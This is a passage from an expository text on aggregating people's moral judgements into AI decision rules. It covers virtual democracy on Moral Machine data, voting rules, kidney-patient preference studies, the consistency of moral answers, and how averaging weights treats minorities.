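A model can match the average scores without matching the mixture of rankings. The three residents would accept delays of about 1, 6 and 11 minutes to avoid waking somebody. The summary model represents a population in which everyone would accept about 5 minutes and people disagree only because of random noise. This makes the final step much easier, whether or not it is a fair way to treat disagreement.

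### Which voting rule?

The system gets its ballots from the summary model, which gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options. The researchers treat each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings. The same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins, while Copeland's rule elects the option that beats the most rivals in head-to-head contests.

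Noothigattu and colleagues avoid both problems with a property they call swap dominance. Let π(σ) be the share of voters who hold the ranking σ, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Option a swap-dominates option b if

π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that puts a above b

For the back stairs to swap-dominate the lift, three things must hold:

- Stairs–lift–corridor is at least as common as lift–stairs–corridor.
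- Stairs–corridor–lift is at least as common as lift–corridor–stairs.
- Corridor–stairs–lift is at least as common as corridor–lift–stairs.

This is a much stricter requirement than a majority for the stairs, and real ballots often don't meet it. Going by their scores, the resident of flat 20 ranks the routes corridor–stairs–lift and nobody ranks them stairs–corridor–lift, so the stairs don't swap-dominate the corridor. The corridor doesn't swap-dominate the stairs either, because the nurse ranks the routes stairs–lift–corridor and nobody ranks them corridor–lift–stairs.

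Ballots from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model always pass the test, because every option has the same kind of noise and the option with the higher average score is more likely to come out ahead. In the summary model, the stairs lead the lift by 0.51. Suppose that, with noise, one of these routes scores −3 and the other −4. The stairs are then e^(2 × 0.51 × 1), or about 2.8, times as likely as the lift to have scored the −3, whatever the corridor scored. For any other pair of unequal scores, the stairs are also more likely to have the higher one. Every ranking with the stairs above the lift is therefore more common than the same ranking with the two exchanged.

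The theorem then assumes only two things about the voting rule. The rule must be monotonic, meaning that moving an option up in people's rankings can't hurt that option or help the others. It must also be neutral, meaning that the options' names don't affect the result. Suppose 60 people rank the stairs first and the lift second, 40 rank the lift first and the stairs second, and all 100 put the corridor last. Could such a rule choose the lift and reject the stairs?

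If a rule chose the lift and rejected the stairs, we could ask 20 of the 60 voters who ranked the stairs above the lift to exchange the two on their ballots. This moves the lift up and the stairs down, so a monotonic rule must still choose the lift and reject the stairs. But the new ballots are the old ones with the names "stairs" and "lift" exchanged, so a neutral rule must now choose the stairs and reject the lift. A rule that is both monotonic and neutral therefore can't choose the lift on the original ballots without also choosing the stairs.

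The general proof uses the same exchange for every pair of rankings. The option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others, so it wins or ties for first under every monotonic and neutral rule. These rules include plurality, Borda, Copeland and most other common rules.

For each option, the car multiplies each of the 23 features by its average weight and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total, without having to hold a vote. This is a reward function of the same form as Abbeel and Ng's, but with weights learned from people's answers.

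The choice of rule matters again if the system skips the summary model. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) did this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a follow-up co-written by Noothigattu. They say that the summary step may have significantly reduced accuracy. They applied their method to a charity that decides which organisation should receive each food donation. There were few voters and no need for a split-second answer, so every voter model could vote separately.

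Voter models make mistakes, so Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule whose result would usually stay the same despite them, and proved that Borda is one. If one option is moderately ahead of another in people's true rankings, the chance that Borda puts the two in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of rules based on majorities in head-to-head contests, including Copeland's, has no such guarantee.

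### What stability adds

Swap dominance determines which option wins from a given set. Stability means that if some of the winners are still available after other options are removed, exactly those winners should win again. Ravikumar, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in the slides *Ethical Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*. If the system would save a dog when the alternatives are a cat and a mouse, it should also save the dog when the only alternative is the cat.

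Voting rules can violate this. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under Borda, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points from each pair of voters with one from each half, and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. If u and v become unavailable, x gets 2 + 0 = 2 points and y gets 1 + 2 = 3, so y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

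Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda and Copeland rules choose consistently across different sets of options when applied to votes from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model. This matters for a car, which would face many different sets of options. But a consistent system can still have terrible priorities, such as always saving a dog before a child.

### What the accuracy figures measure

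The first experiments used artificial voters so that the researchers knew each voter's true weights. They created 20 voters with ten features each and had them compare pairs of random outcomes. The algorithm learned a model of each voter from these comparisons. The researchers then used Borda to combine the models' rankings of five new options, and checked how often the winner matched the winner under the true weights.

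The two winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Guessing would give 20%. These figures measure the learning step under ideal conditions, because the artificial voters followed the Thurstone-Mosteller model exactly.

They also depend on the number of features and voters, as further tests in the appendix show:

| Artificial voters | 30 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
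|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters, 10 features | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 voters, 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The last row is closest to Moral Machine in number of features, but Moral Machine has 23 features and fewer than half of the 30 comparisons. However, it has far more voters, and the second row suggests that some errors in individual models cancel out in the collective choice.

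A separate test with artificial voters checked the summarisation step. Given everyone's true weights, the summary model picked the same winner as Borda more often as the number of voters grew, up to 93.9% of the time.

The researchers repeated this test with the 1.3 million models they learned from Moral Machine. To approximate a full vote, they repeatedly picked a voter model at random and drew a ranking from it, then applied Borda to all the rankings. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as this vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options. Agreement fell gradually to 95.1% when there were ten.

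These last two percentages measure how well one summary model stands in for 1.3 million voter models, and the test involves no human answers. If a programming error reversed the sign of every weight in every voter model, each model would prefer whatever its voter liked least. The summary model's weights would also be reversed. With two options, both methods would then pick the opposite outcome in every dilemma, and they would still agree 98.2% of the time.

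Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the learning step on the Moral Machine data as they did on artificial data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a new dilemma. They could still have run a more modest test by holding back a few of each person's answers and checking whether the voter model predicted them. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) evaluated other models this way in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, training them on each visitor's first eight answers and testing them on the other five.

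### More weights than answers

Held-out answers would have been especially useful because each voter gave so few answers relative to the number of weights in the model. The average voter gave about 14 answers, while the model has 23 weights, or 22 without the redundant total. With that many weights, the algorithm can usually fit all 14 answers perfectly, even if the voter chose each one by tossing a coin. It can't do so when answers directly conflict, as when a voter saves the woman in one dilemma and the man in an otherwise identical one.

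A perfect fit sounds like good news, but it means that the best weights are infinite. Suppose some set of weights gives the chosen outcome an advantage of 0.5 in each of the 14 dilemmas. If we multiply all the weights by the same number, the model becomes more confident and the observed answers become more probable:

| Weights multiplied by | Advantage in each dilemma | Probability of all 14 answers |
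|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 72% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.9996% |

The probability keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it, so no finite weights are best. Tang and Ye (2019) state the general condition in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*. A finite best fit exists only if the data overlap, which means that every set of weights other than all zeros gets at least one answer wrong. This holds for both the normal and logistic versions of the model.

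More answers would eventually produce an overlap. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes a result by Thomas Cover for large data sets in which the answers are unrelated to the features. In such data, a perfect fit is almost certain if the number of weights is more than half the number of answers, and almost impossible if it is less than half. As a rough guide, a model with 22 weights would need at least 44 answers per person to avoid a perfect fit. People who answer systematically would need to give more, because systematic answers are easier to fit perfectly.

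The problem is well known in statistics, but Noothigattu and colleagues don't mention it in their paper. Neither their formula nor the version in Ravikumar's slides contains anything to keep the weights finite. Two of the group, Noothigattu and Procaccia, later acknowledged the general difficulty in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, written with Peters. They give the example of an option that wins all its comparisons, so that raising its score always improves the fit.

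An algorithm has to stop at some point, so it still returns finite weights for these voters, but the size of the weights depends on when it stops. Their size doesn't change which outcome a single voter's model prefers, since multiplying all the weights by ten leaves its scores in the same order. But it does affect the average, because a voter whose weights are ten times larger has ten times the influence on the summary model, unlike in an election, where everyone has one vote. If two voters prefer the lift by 1 point each and a third prefers the stairs by 3, the stairs have the higher average score even though most voters prefer the lift.

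The summary model's 98.2% agreement with the full vote suggests that a few voters with very large weights did not dominate the average. The full vote drew voter models at random with equal probability, so a summary model dominated by those few voters could hardly have matched it so often.

However, infinite weights are only a symptom of having too little information about each person. Many sets of weights fit a person's 14 answers perfectly but predict different answers to the next dilemma. If a visitor saved a female doctor instead of a homeless man, the reason may be her sex, her profession or his homelessness. Two dilemmas about gender and two about social status may not be enough to tell which.

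Statisticians have several ways to keep the weights finite. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* develops a method for the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The method subtracts a penalty for large values from the quantity to be maximised. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gets a similar effect by adding imaginary comparisons to the data. For example, if a player has won all five games against an opponent, the maximum likelihood estimate of their chance of winning the next game is 100%. Adding one imaginary win for each player lowers the estimate to 6/7, or 86%.

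Kim and colleagues also use information about other people to estimate each person's weights. They assume that these weights come from a normal distribution around the average for a group, such as a country. If a visitor gave only a few answers, their estimated weights stay close to the group's average and differ from it only as far as the answers justify. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high value on saving babies usually put a high value on saving pregnant women, then a person's answer about a baby also provides some evidence of how much they value saving pregnant women.

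### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for truly accurate models, and they recommend the approach of Kim and colleagues as a remedy. They also accept that visitors to the website may be badly informed or answer without much thought, but they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the system combines the models. That expectation is reasonable for careless clicks, but not for a mistake that most people share, such as the residents' indifference to the cleaners.

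The paper also questions whether two of the features, gender and profession, should have any influence on who lives, which raises the question of whether the system should learn weights for them at all. It also calls the outcomes too coarse because they leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. In the dilemmas that visitors judged, one group always dies. A real car might have to choose between a 10% chance of killing one person and a 60% chance of breaking another's leg, but none of the 18 million comparisons involves such a choice.

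The researchers also suggest ways to improve the model. A voter's score could be more complicated than a weighted sum, though learning and averaging would then need new methods. The summary could be a mixture of several models instead of one, which might represent the voters more accurately. But the theorem about swap dominance would no longer apply, so the researchers would again have to choose a voting rule.

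They consider it most important to add ethical or legal principles, at least in simpler settings where people can state them. The principles would not have to cover every case, because the system could use the vote whenever they gave no answer. For instance, a rule might forbid the car to consider anyone's gender or profession, while the vote would determine how much it should matter that somebody crossed on a red light.

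## How well do learned models predict a person's moral judgements?

Researchers have tested whether models can predict answers hidden during training, both for Moral Machine visitors and for people choosing between kidney patients. The models often do well, but people don't always give the same answer when they see a question twice, which limits how accurate any model can be. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test their voter models this way.

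### Learning about one person from everyone else

Children see adults make only a few moral choices, mostly about particular people, yet they learn to judge cases that involve strangers. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes that they do this by learning how much weight an adult gives to six kinds of relationship, rather than learning separately how much the adult cares about each person. The six are oneself, family, one's own group, people one has exchanged favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and people in general. The child works out how much the adult values somebody by adding up the weights for all the relationships the adult has with that person, plus any personal attachment.

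Suppose the night porter gives family a weight of 0.5, the porter's own group 0.2 and people in general 0.1. The weights add, so a brother in the same group counts for 0.8 and a stranger for 0.1. If the porter's sister, who is also in the group, moves into the building, we can predict that the porter will take as much care not to wake her as not to wake the brother, even though we have never seen the porter pass her door.

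The child infers the weights much as in Bayesian IRL, and starts by assuming that members of a group have similar weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, with a learner who mostly saw its own relatives and its own group. After up to 2,000 observations, the learner had good estimates of the weights of agents it saw often but was still unsure about the other group's. Because the agents followed the model's own formula, the simulation shows that such weights can be learned, but it doesn't show that people have them.

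Kim, Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and colleagues applied the idea to Moral Machine. They assigned weights to abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor", rather than to each character, so a person's answer about an old man also provides evidence about how they would judge an old woman.

The model's pull towards the group average works like this for a single weight, with invented numbers. In the visitor's group, the typical weight on saving a child is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The visitor's own few answers suggest 7, with an uncertainty of 2. The best estimate counts each number in proportion to 1 divided by its variance:

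(4/1 + 7/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 4.6

If the visitor answered enough questions to reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the estimate would rise to 6.4.

Kim and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones, using data from 10,000 visitors. The first two gave everyone the same weights, one with a weight for each character and the other with weights for the abstract features. The third learned each visitor's weights only from that visitor's answers. The full model predicted the hidden answers better than all three. It beat the first two because visitors differ from one another, and the third because eight answers alone are too few to learn a visitor's weights. As the sample grew from 4 visitors to 128, the full model improved, while the third performed the same.

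The researchers also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to answer. Visitors were slower on dilemmas where the model predicted a choice close to 50:50. The model was not fitted to the response times, so this is some evidence that its scores reflect how difficult people find a dilemma.

### Who should get the kidney?

Research on kidney patients has collected more answers from each participant. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm works out the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked whether the public's moral judgements could help the algorithm choose between equally good sets of swaps.

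The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should and should not count. The attributes people most often said should count were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The researchers then gave each of these attributes two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. This makes 8 types of patient and 28 pairs. A further 289 online workers judged all 28 pairs.

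Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers and gave each type a score, using the logistic version of the random utility model. The probability that a person picks type i over type j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy young light drinker scored 1, an otherwise identical patient with cancer scored 0.236, and the old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003. The model therefore predicts that people choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1/(1 + 0.236)).

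The algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible that day. It uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that reach this number. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the highest-scoring type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The scores mostly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match, since the others usually found a donor anyway.

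Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the matches. A model used only to break ties mainly has to get the order right. But we can't tell from one order for 289 people what any particular person would choose, and each worker judged each pair only once.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers changed the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their attributes so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

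On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, while patient B would gain 20 and could work twice as many hours after the operation. But A had waited longer, had an elderly dependant and was underweight, while B was obese and had no dependants. Participants chose A 53% of the time. They took an average of 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they reversed it, so haste is a poor explanation for the reversals. The number of differing attributes doesn't explain them either, because one of the easy pairs also differed on all five. Reversals were more common when a person's fitted weights gave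 the two patients similar scores, which is consistent with people's slow answers to close dilemmas on Moral Machine.

Such reversals also happen with other dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on whether somebody should sacrifice a few people to save others.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people did so for about 74%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so were less precise. When the researchers simulated participants who applied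 a fixed rule without mistakes, two single-session models of the same participant still gave the same prediction for only about 88% of pairs. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from having too few answers per session.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Reversals limit how accurate a model can be. Suppose that somebody who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer 85% of the time. Suppose also that each answer is an independent draw, with a fixed probability p of picking their usual patient. The two answers match if the person picks the usual patient both times or the other patient both times:

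p² + (1 − p)² = 0.85

This gives p = 0.918, so the person picks their usual patient about 92% of the time. A model that sees only the descriptions of the patients has to make the same prediction every time. Its best prediction is the usual answer, which will be wrong about 8% of the time no matter how much data or computing power the model has.

Boerstler and colleagues report how often people gave their usual answer, and this rate can be used directly as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, no model can predict their answer to that pair correctly more than 86% of the time. The chance that two of their answers to the pair match is lower, at 76%.

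Even these figures are a little too high, because a person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone with no preference, who answered the same dilemma ten times by tossing a fair coin, would still give their usual answer 62% of the time on average.

The best models of individuals predict about 90% of hidden answers on the data from these two studies, which is similar to the accuracy of the models that the food charity used. There doesn't seem to be much room for improvement, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. When pairs were repeated, people gave their usual answer 96% of the time in the first study and 93% in the second, averaged over easy and hard pairs. The researchers picked the repeated pairs by hand, so these percentages may be different for ordinary pairs.

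An overall accuracy of 90% can also hide worse performance on the hard pairs, which matter more because people rarely need help with the easy ones. If half the pairs are easy and the model gets 99% of those right, it needs only 81% on the hard half to average 90%.

### Do weights miss the way people reason?

A model can predict a person's answers without reaching them the way the person did. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would choose between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. For instance, some people cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others considered fewer attributes, or gave each patient a point for every attribute in their favour.

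A weighted sum can mispredict choices that depend on a threshold, such as whether a patient has any children. Suppose that someone gives a patient 3 points for having any children and 1 point for each decade of life gained. A weighted sum has to count each child equally, so it might give 1.5 points per child and the same 1 point per decade. It then prefers a patient with two children and one decade to gain (4 points) over one with one child and two decades to gain (3.5 points). The person would choose the second patient, by 5 points to 4.

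The weighted sum gets 3 of the 36 pairs wrong, and no other choice of weights does better. It also ranks one option above the other in 3 more pairs where the person has no preference. The loss of accuracy is small, but the errors follow a pattern, because the model favours larger families and the person doesn't.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn such rules. The model converts each attribute into points, using a curve that it learns from the person's answers, then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. The curve can be a straight line, a step, or a slope that flattens out, and it can depend on the value of another attribute. If every curve is a straight line that ignores the other attributes, the model is the ordinary weighted sum.

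The researchers fitted the model to 15 people from Boerstler and colleagues' first study and 40 from the second. They also created five simulated people who used rules taken from the interviews. The table gives the average accuracy on hidden answers:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
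| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model has a clear advantage only on the simulated people, where the researchers knew that everybody used such rules. It predicts real people's answers about as well as a weighted sum does, so its main attraction is that it may explain those answers better.

For example, according to the two-stage model, participant P4 mainly cared about dependants and drinking and mostly ignored past crimes. Having one dependant instead of none made a big difference, but a second added little. The years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. A weighted sum also showed that dependants and drinking were important and crimes were not, but it didn't capture the other two patterns.

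We should be cautious about this account of P4. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's hidden answers and the weighted sum predicted 76%, but each figure varied by 4 or 5 points depending on which answers the researchers hid. The 2-point gap is too small to show which model describes P4's reasoning.

For the simulated people, we can compare the model's explanation with the true rule. One of them gave a patient a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having any dependants, and a point for having waited more than six years. The two-stage model found both thresholds, but its accuracy was only 76%, against 74% for the weighted sum, because this simulated person also added random noise to the scores. The noise means that a patient who is one point ahead is chosen only 84% of the time and ties are decided at random, so even a model that knew the rule exactly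 would make many mistakes.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) applied machine learning to the large Moral Machine dataset to refine a model step by step. They wanted it to predict people's choices accurately and still be simple enough to explain them.

### When the same act can be right or wrong

The kidney questions present each patient as a short list of attributes. Outside experiments, people usually judge events described in words, and they may condemn an act in one story and approve of it in another. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes COMETH, a system built to predict such judgements.

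They wrote 300 short scenarios with the help of a language model, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support somebody, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. The 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, each judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support". About 17 people therefore judged each scenario. COMETH learns from their answers in three steps:

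1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main act, and a clustering algorithm groups scenarios that share an act.
2. Within each act, COMETH sorts the scenarios into contexts according to how people's verdicts were divided. A scenario joins the context with the most similar division, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. A language model lists the facts that scenarios in a context have in common, such as explicit consent to euthanasia. COMETH then learns how strongly each fact points to each context.

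To predict a verdict, COMETH uses the facts of the scenario to choose a context and gives the most common verdict there.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Ten of the 17 participants supported the farmer, four were neutral and three blamed him. COMETH put the scenario in a context where 59% of verdicts were "support". The facts it used included "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". But the scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed or as attacking anyone. If "armed attacker" means the stranger, the language model invented the detail that would most excuse the shooting.

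On average, COMETH's prediction matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same language models when simply prompted for a verdict. COMETH did better on euthanasia and killing to protect than on stealing and protest, where people disagreed more.

This comparison uses a weak baseline. The prompted models did no better than picking one of the three verdicts at random, which would be right a third of the time. They were also small open models, with 7 to 80 billion parameters, and much weaker than today's leading models. Llama, one of the three models, scored between 41% and 64% depending on the wording of the prompt, and the top of that range is above COMETH's average. COMETH also had the advantage of learning from the participants' verdicts.

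Predicting the majority's judgement is also different from predicting one person's. Someone who predicted that every participant would support the farmer, as most did, would be wrong about 7 of the 17. These errors come from disagreement between people, so they would remain even if each person always gave the same answer when asked again.

### Noise or a change of mind?

If somebody chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, one explanation is noise. They may have been tired or misread a number. Noise of this kind partly cancels out across people. Suppose that 60% of people favour A, and that everyone gives their real view 86% of the time. The share of answers for A is then

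0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 57%

The majority is smaller, but A still wins if enough people answer. The cancelling doesn't help a tool meant to act for one particular person.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone may also reverse their answer because they are indifferent. If they think both patients have an equal claim, they may pick either one each time without changing their view.

A third explanation is that people form or change their judgements as they answer. Someone who has never had to weigh a long wait against having an elderly dependant may have no view until asked. Of the 20 people interviewed, 4 changed their opinions during the interview and 6 said they were unsure of their decisions. Some of those 6 said they might choose differently if they knew more about the patients.

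The limit on a model's accuracy depends on which explanation applies. For example, two people might each see the same pair of patients ten times and choose each patient five times, so both score 50% for consistency. The first tosses a coin each time, so no model can predict their choices better than chance. The second chooses A in the first five sessions, then changes their mind and chooses B from then on. A model that gives more weight to recent answers could predict the second person's choices almost perfectly.

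*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. In each session they judged 60 pairs of kidney patients described by eight attributes, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Of the 1,410 people who started, only these 404 kept coming back and passed the attention checks, so the general public may be less consistent.

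Keswani and colleagues divided people by how consistent their answers were and by how much their fitted models changed between sessions. The 147 people with consistent answers and stable models started with fairly simple models, which became simpler over time as they relied more on the attribute that mattered most to them. The researchers give two possible reasons, either of which could produce the same choices. Practice may have helped these people work out what they really cared about, so a model should follow their later answers. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading the whole list, which would make their earlier answers the better guide.

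Another 153 people were unsteady on both counts. Models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steady group. Noise could explain that gap, since erratic answers also produce erratic weights. But for this group, a model trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead it had to predict, which constant noise would not cause. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions tested. Either these people's views were changing, or their answers became more erratic as the study went on. Across all participants, models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The sessions covered only about two weeks, and larger changes of mind might take longer to appear.

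A person's moral views can change for better or worse. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people adjust their moral weights to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who becomes friends with Jim, a man escaping slavery, and comes to value people he had been taught to disregard. A model that treated Huck's later choices as noise would average out this improvement. But in the paper's simulations, the same mechanism could make someone who hated one individual care less about a whole group. A model that always followed a person's latest answers would copy both kinds of change.

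Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. If a participant switches to patient B and explains that they had overlooked B's children, we have a reason to trust the second answer that we wouldn't have if they couldn't say why they switched.

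## What happens to disagreement when many judgements become one function?

Even if every resident of the apartment building gave consistent answers and good reasons for them, the residents would still disagree, and the robot can take only one route at a time. Researchers have combined people's judgements by averaging the weights in each person's model, fitting one model to everybody's answers, or letting the individual models vote. The robot may behave differently depending on which method is used, even if the residents are the same.

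### An average is not a vote

Suppose three residents judge routes only by whether the robot crosses the courtyard. Their voter models give this feature weights of −1, −1 and +3. The average is +0.33, so the summary model scores routes through the courtyard higher, even though two of the three residents oppose crossing it.

The Thurstone-Mosteller formula gives the chance that each resident would choose a route through the courtyard over an otherwise identical route that avoids it:

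| | Weight | Chance of choosing the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| First resident | −1 | 0.16 |
| Second resident | −1 | 0.16 |
| Third resident | +3 | 0.999 |
| Mean of the three chances | | 0.44 |
| Summary model | +0.33 | 0.63 |

If we repeatedly picked a resident at random and asked, we would hear "courtyard" 44% of the time, but the summary model predicts 63%. The third resident's chance of saying "courtyard" can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can raise the average chance. Weights have no upper limit, so a single large weight can raise the average weight by any amount.

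A large weight may reflect consistent answers rather than strong feeling, as with the nurse in flat 12, so we can't defend the average by saying that the third resident feels three times as strongly as the others. A resident who hates the courtyard route but misreads one question in six would get a weight of about −1, while someone who mildly likes it and always ticks the same box would get a much larger one.

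The summary model agreed closely with a full vote on the Moral Machine data, which suggests that averaging and voting may rarely conflict in practice. But one person with extreme weights can shift the average much more in a small building than among 1.3 million people.

A simple fix is to rescale each person's weights before averaging, so that their squares add up to 1. The three residents' weights become −1, −1 and +1, and the average sides with the majority. With several features, though, rescaling does not make the average fair to everyone.

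### What a minority gets

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse averaging when each person's list of weights is treated as an arrow and all the arrows have the same length. They imagine a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. The angle between the two groups' arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree about a fraction of pairs of options equal to that angle divided by 180°.

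Suppose 70% of residents care only about speed and 30% care only about quiet. Their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart, so they disagree about half of all pairs. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2° from the majority's arrow. The share of disputes that the minority wins is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

or 23.2/90, which is 26%. The minority therefore wins slightly less often than its 30% share of the population would suggest. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

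| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on a third of pairs | On half | On five-sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | wins 9% of disputes | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | wins 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | wins 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority gets its way in almost its proportional share of disputes when the groups mostly agree, but in a much smaller share when they disagree about nearly everything.

Whether this counts as tyranny depends on the alternative. If the two groups voted on each pair of routes, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging honest answers is better for the minority than majority rule. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with proportional influence, a more demanding standard.

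The paper's title fits better when people answer strategically. In the building, the majority could report weights of (0.90, −0.43) instead of (1, 0), as if they enjoyed having people woken up. The average would then be

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

and quiet would no longer affect the robot's decisions at all. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report. The two reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium where the groups don't randomise their reports.

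Sometimes there is no such equilibrium, because whatever one group reports gives the other a reason to change its answer. This happens when the arrows are at least about 155° apart if the minority is 30%, or at least about 138° apart if it is 40%.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group would not have to conspire, because each person only needs to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. I doubt that many Moral Machine visitors lied in this way, since they had little reason to think that a real car would use their answers. Residents who see the robot every day have more to gain from lying and a better idea of what their neighbours want.

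The paper considers two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight separately would remove any one person's incentive to lie. But with two groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority would win no disputes even if everybody were honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average.

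Economists have objected that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. The objection seems weaker for a delivery robot that picks a new resident every night than for a carmaker that picks one person for its whole fleet. Feffer and colleagues don't think a better formula would be enough, and suggest that people also need ways to discuss and reconcile their values.

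### One model for everybody's answers

Researchers often skip the individual models and fit one random utility model to everyone's answers together, as Freedman and colleagues did with the kidney patients. This treats the population as a single person who sometimes gives inconsistent answers. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu and colleagues call that a "leap of faith". They check whether the resulting ranking satisfies four conditions from social choice theory, which roughly say the following:

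| Condition | What it requires | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra answer for x over y can't hurt x or help y | Yes |
| Majority consistency | If the majorities on all pairs fit a single order, the ranking follows it | No |
| Separability | If two sets of data each put x above y, so does the combined set | No |

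In their example of majority consistency failing, we can call the options stairs, corridor and lift. People choose the stairs over the corridor 3 times to 2, and over the lift by the same margin. They choose the corridor over the lift 10 times to 1. Majorities therefore rank the stairs first, the corridor second and the lift third. But the fitted scores are 0 for the stairs, 0.22 for the corridor and −0.75 for the lift, so the corridor comes first. The corridor's lopsided win over the lift raises its score enough to outweigh the narrow majority for the stairs.

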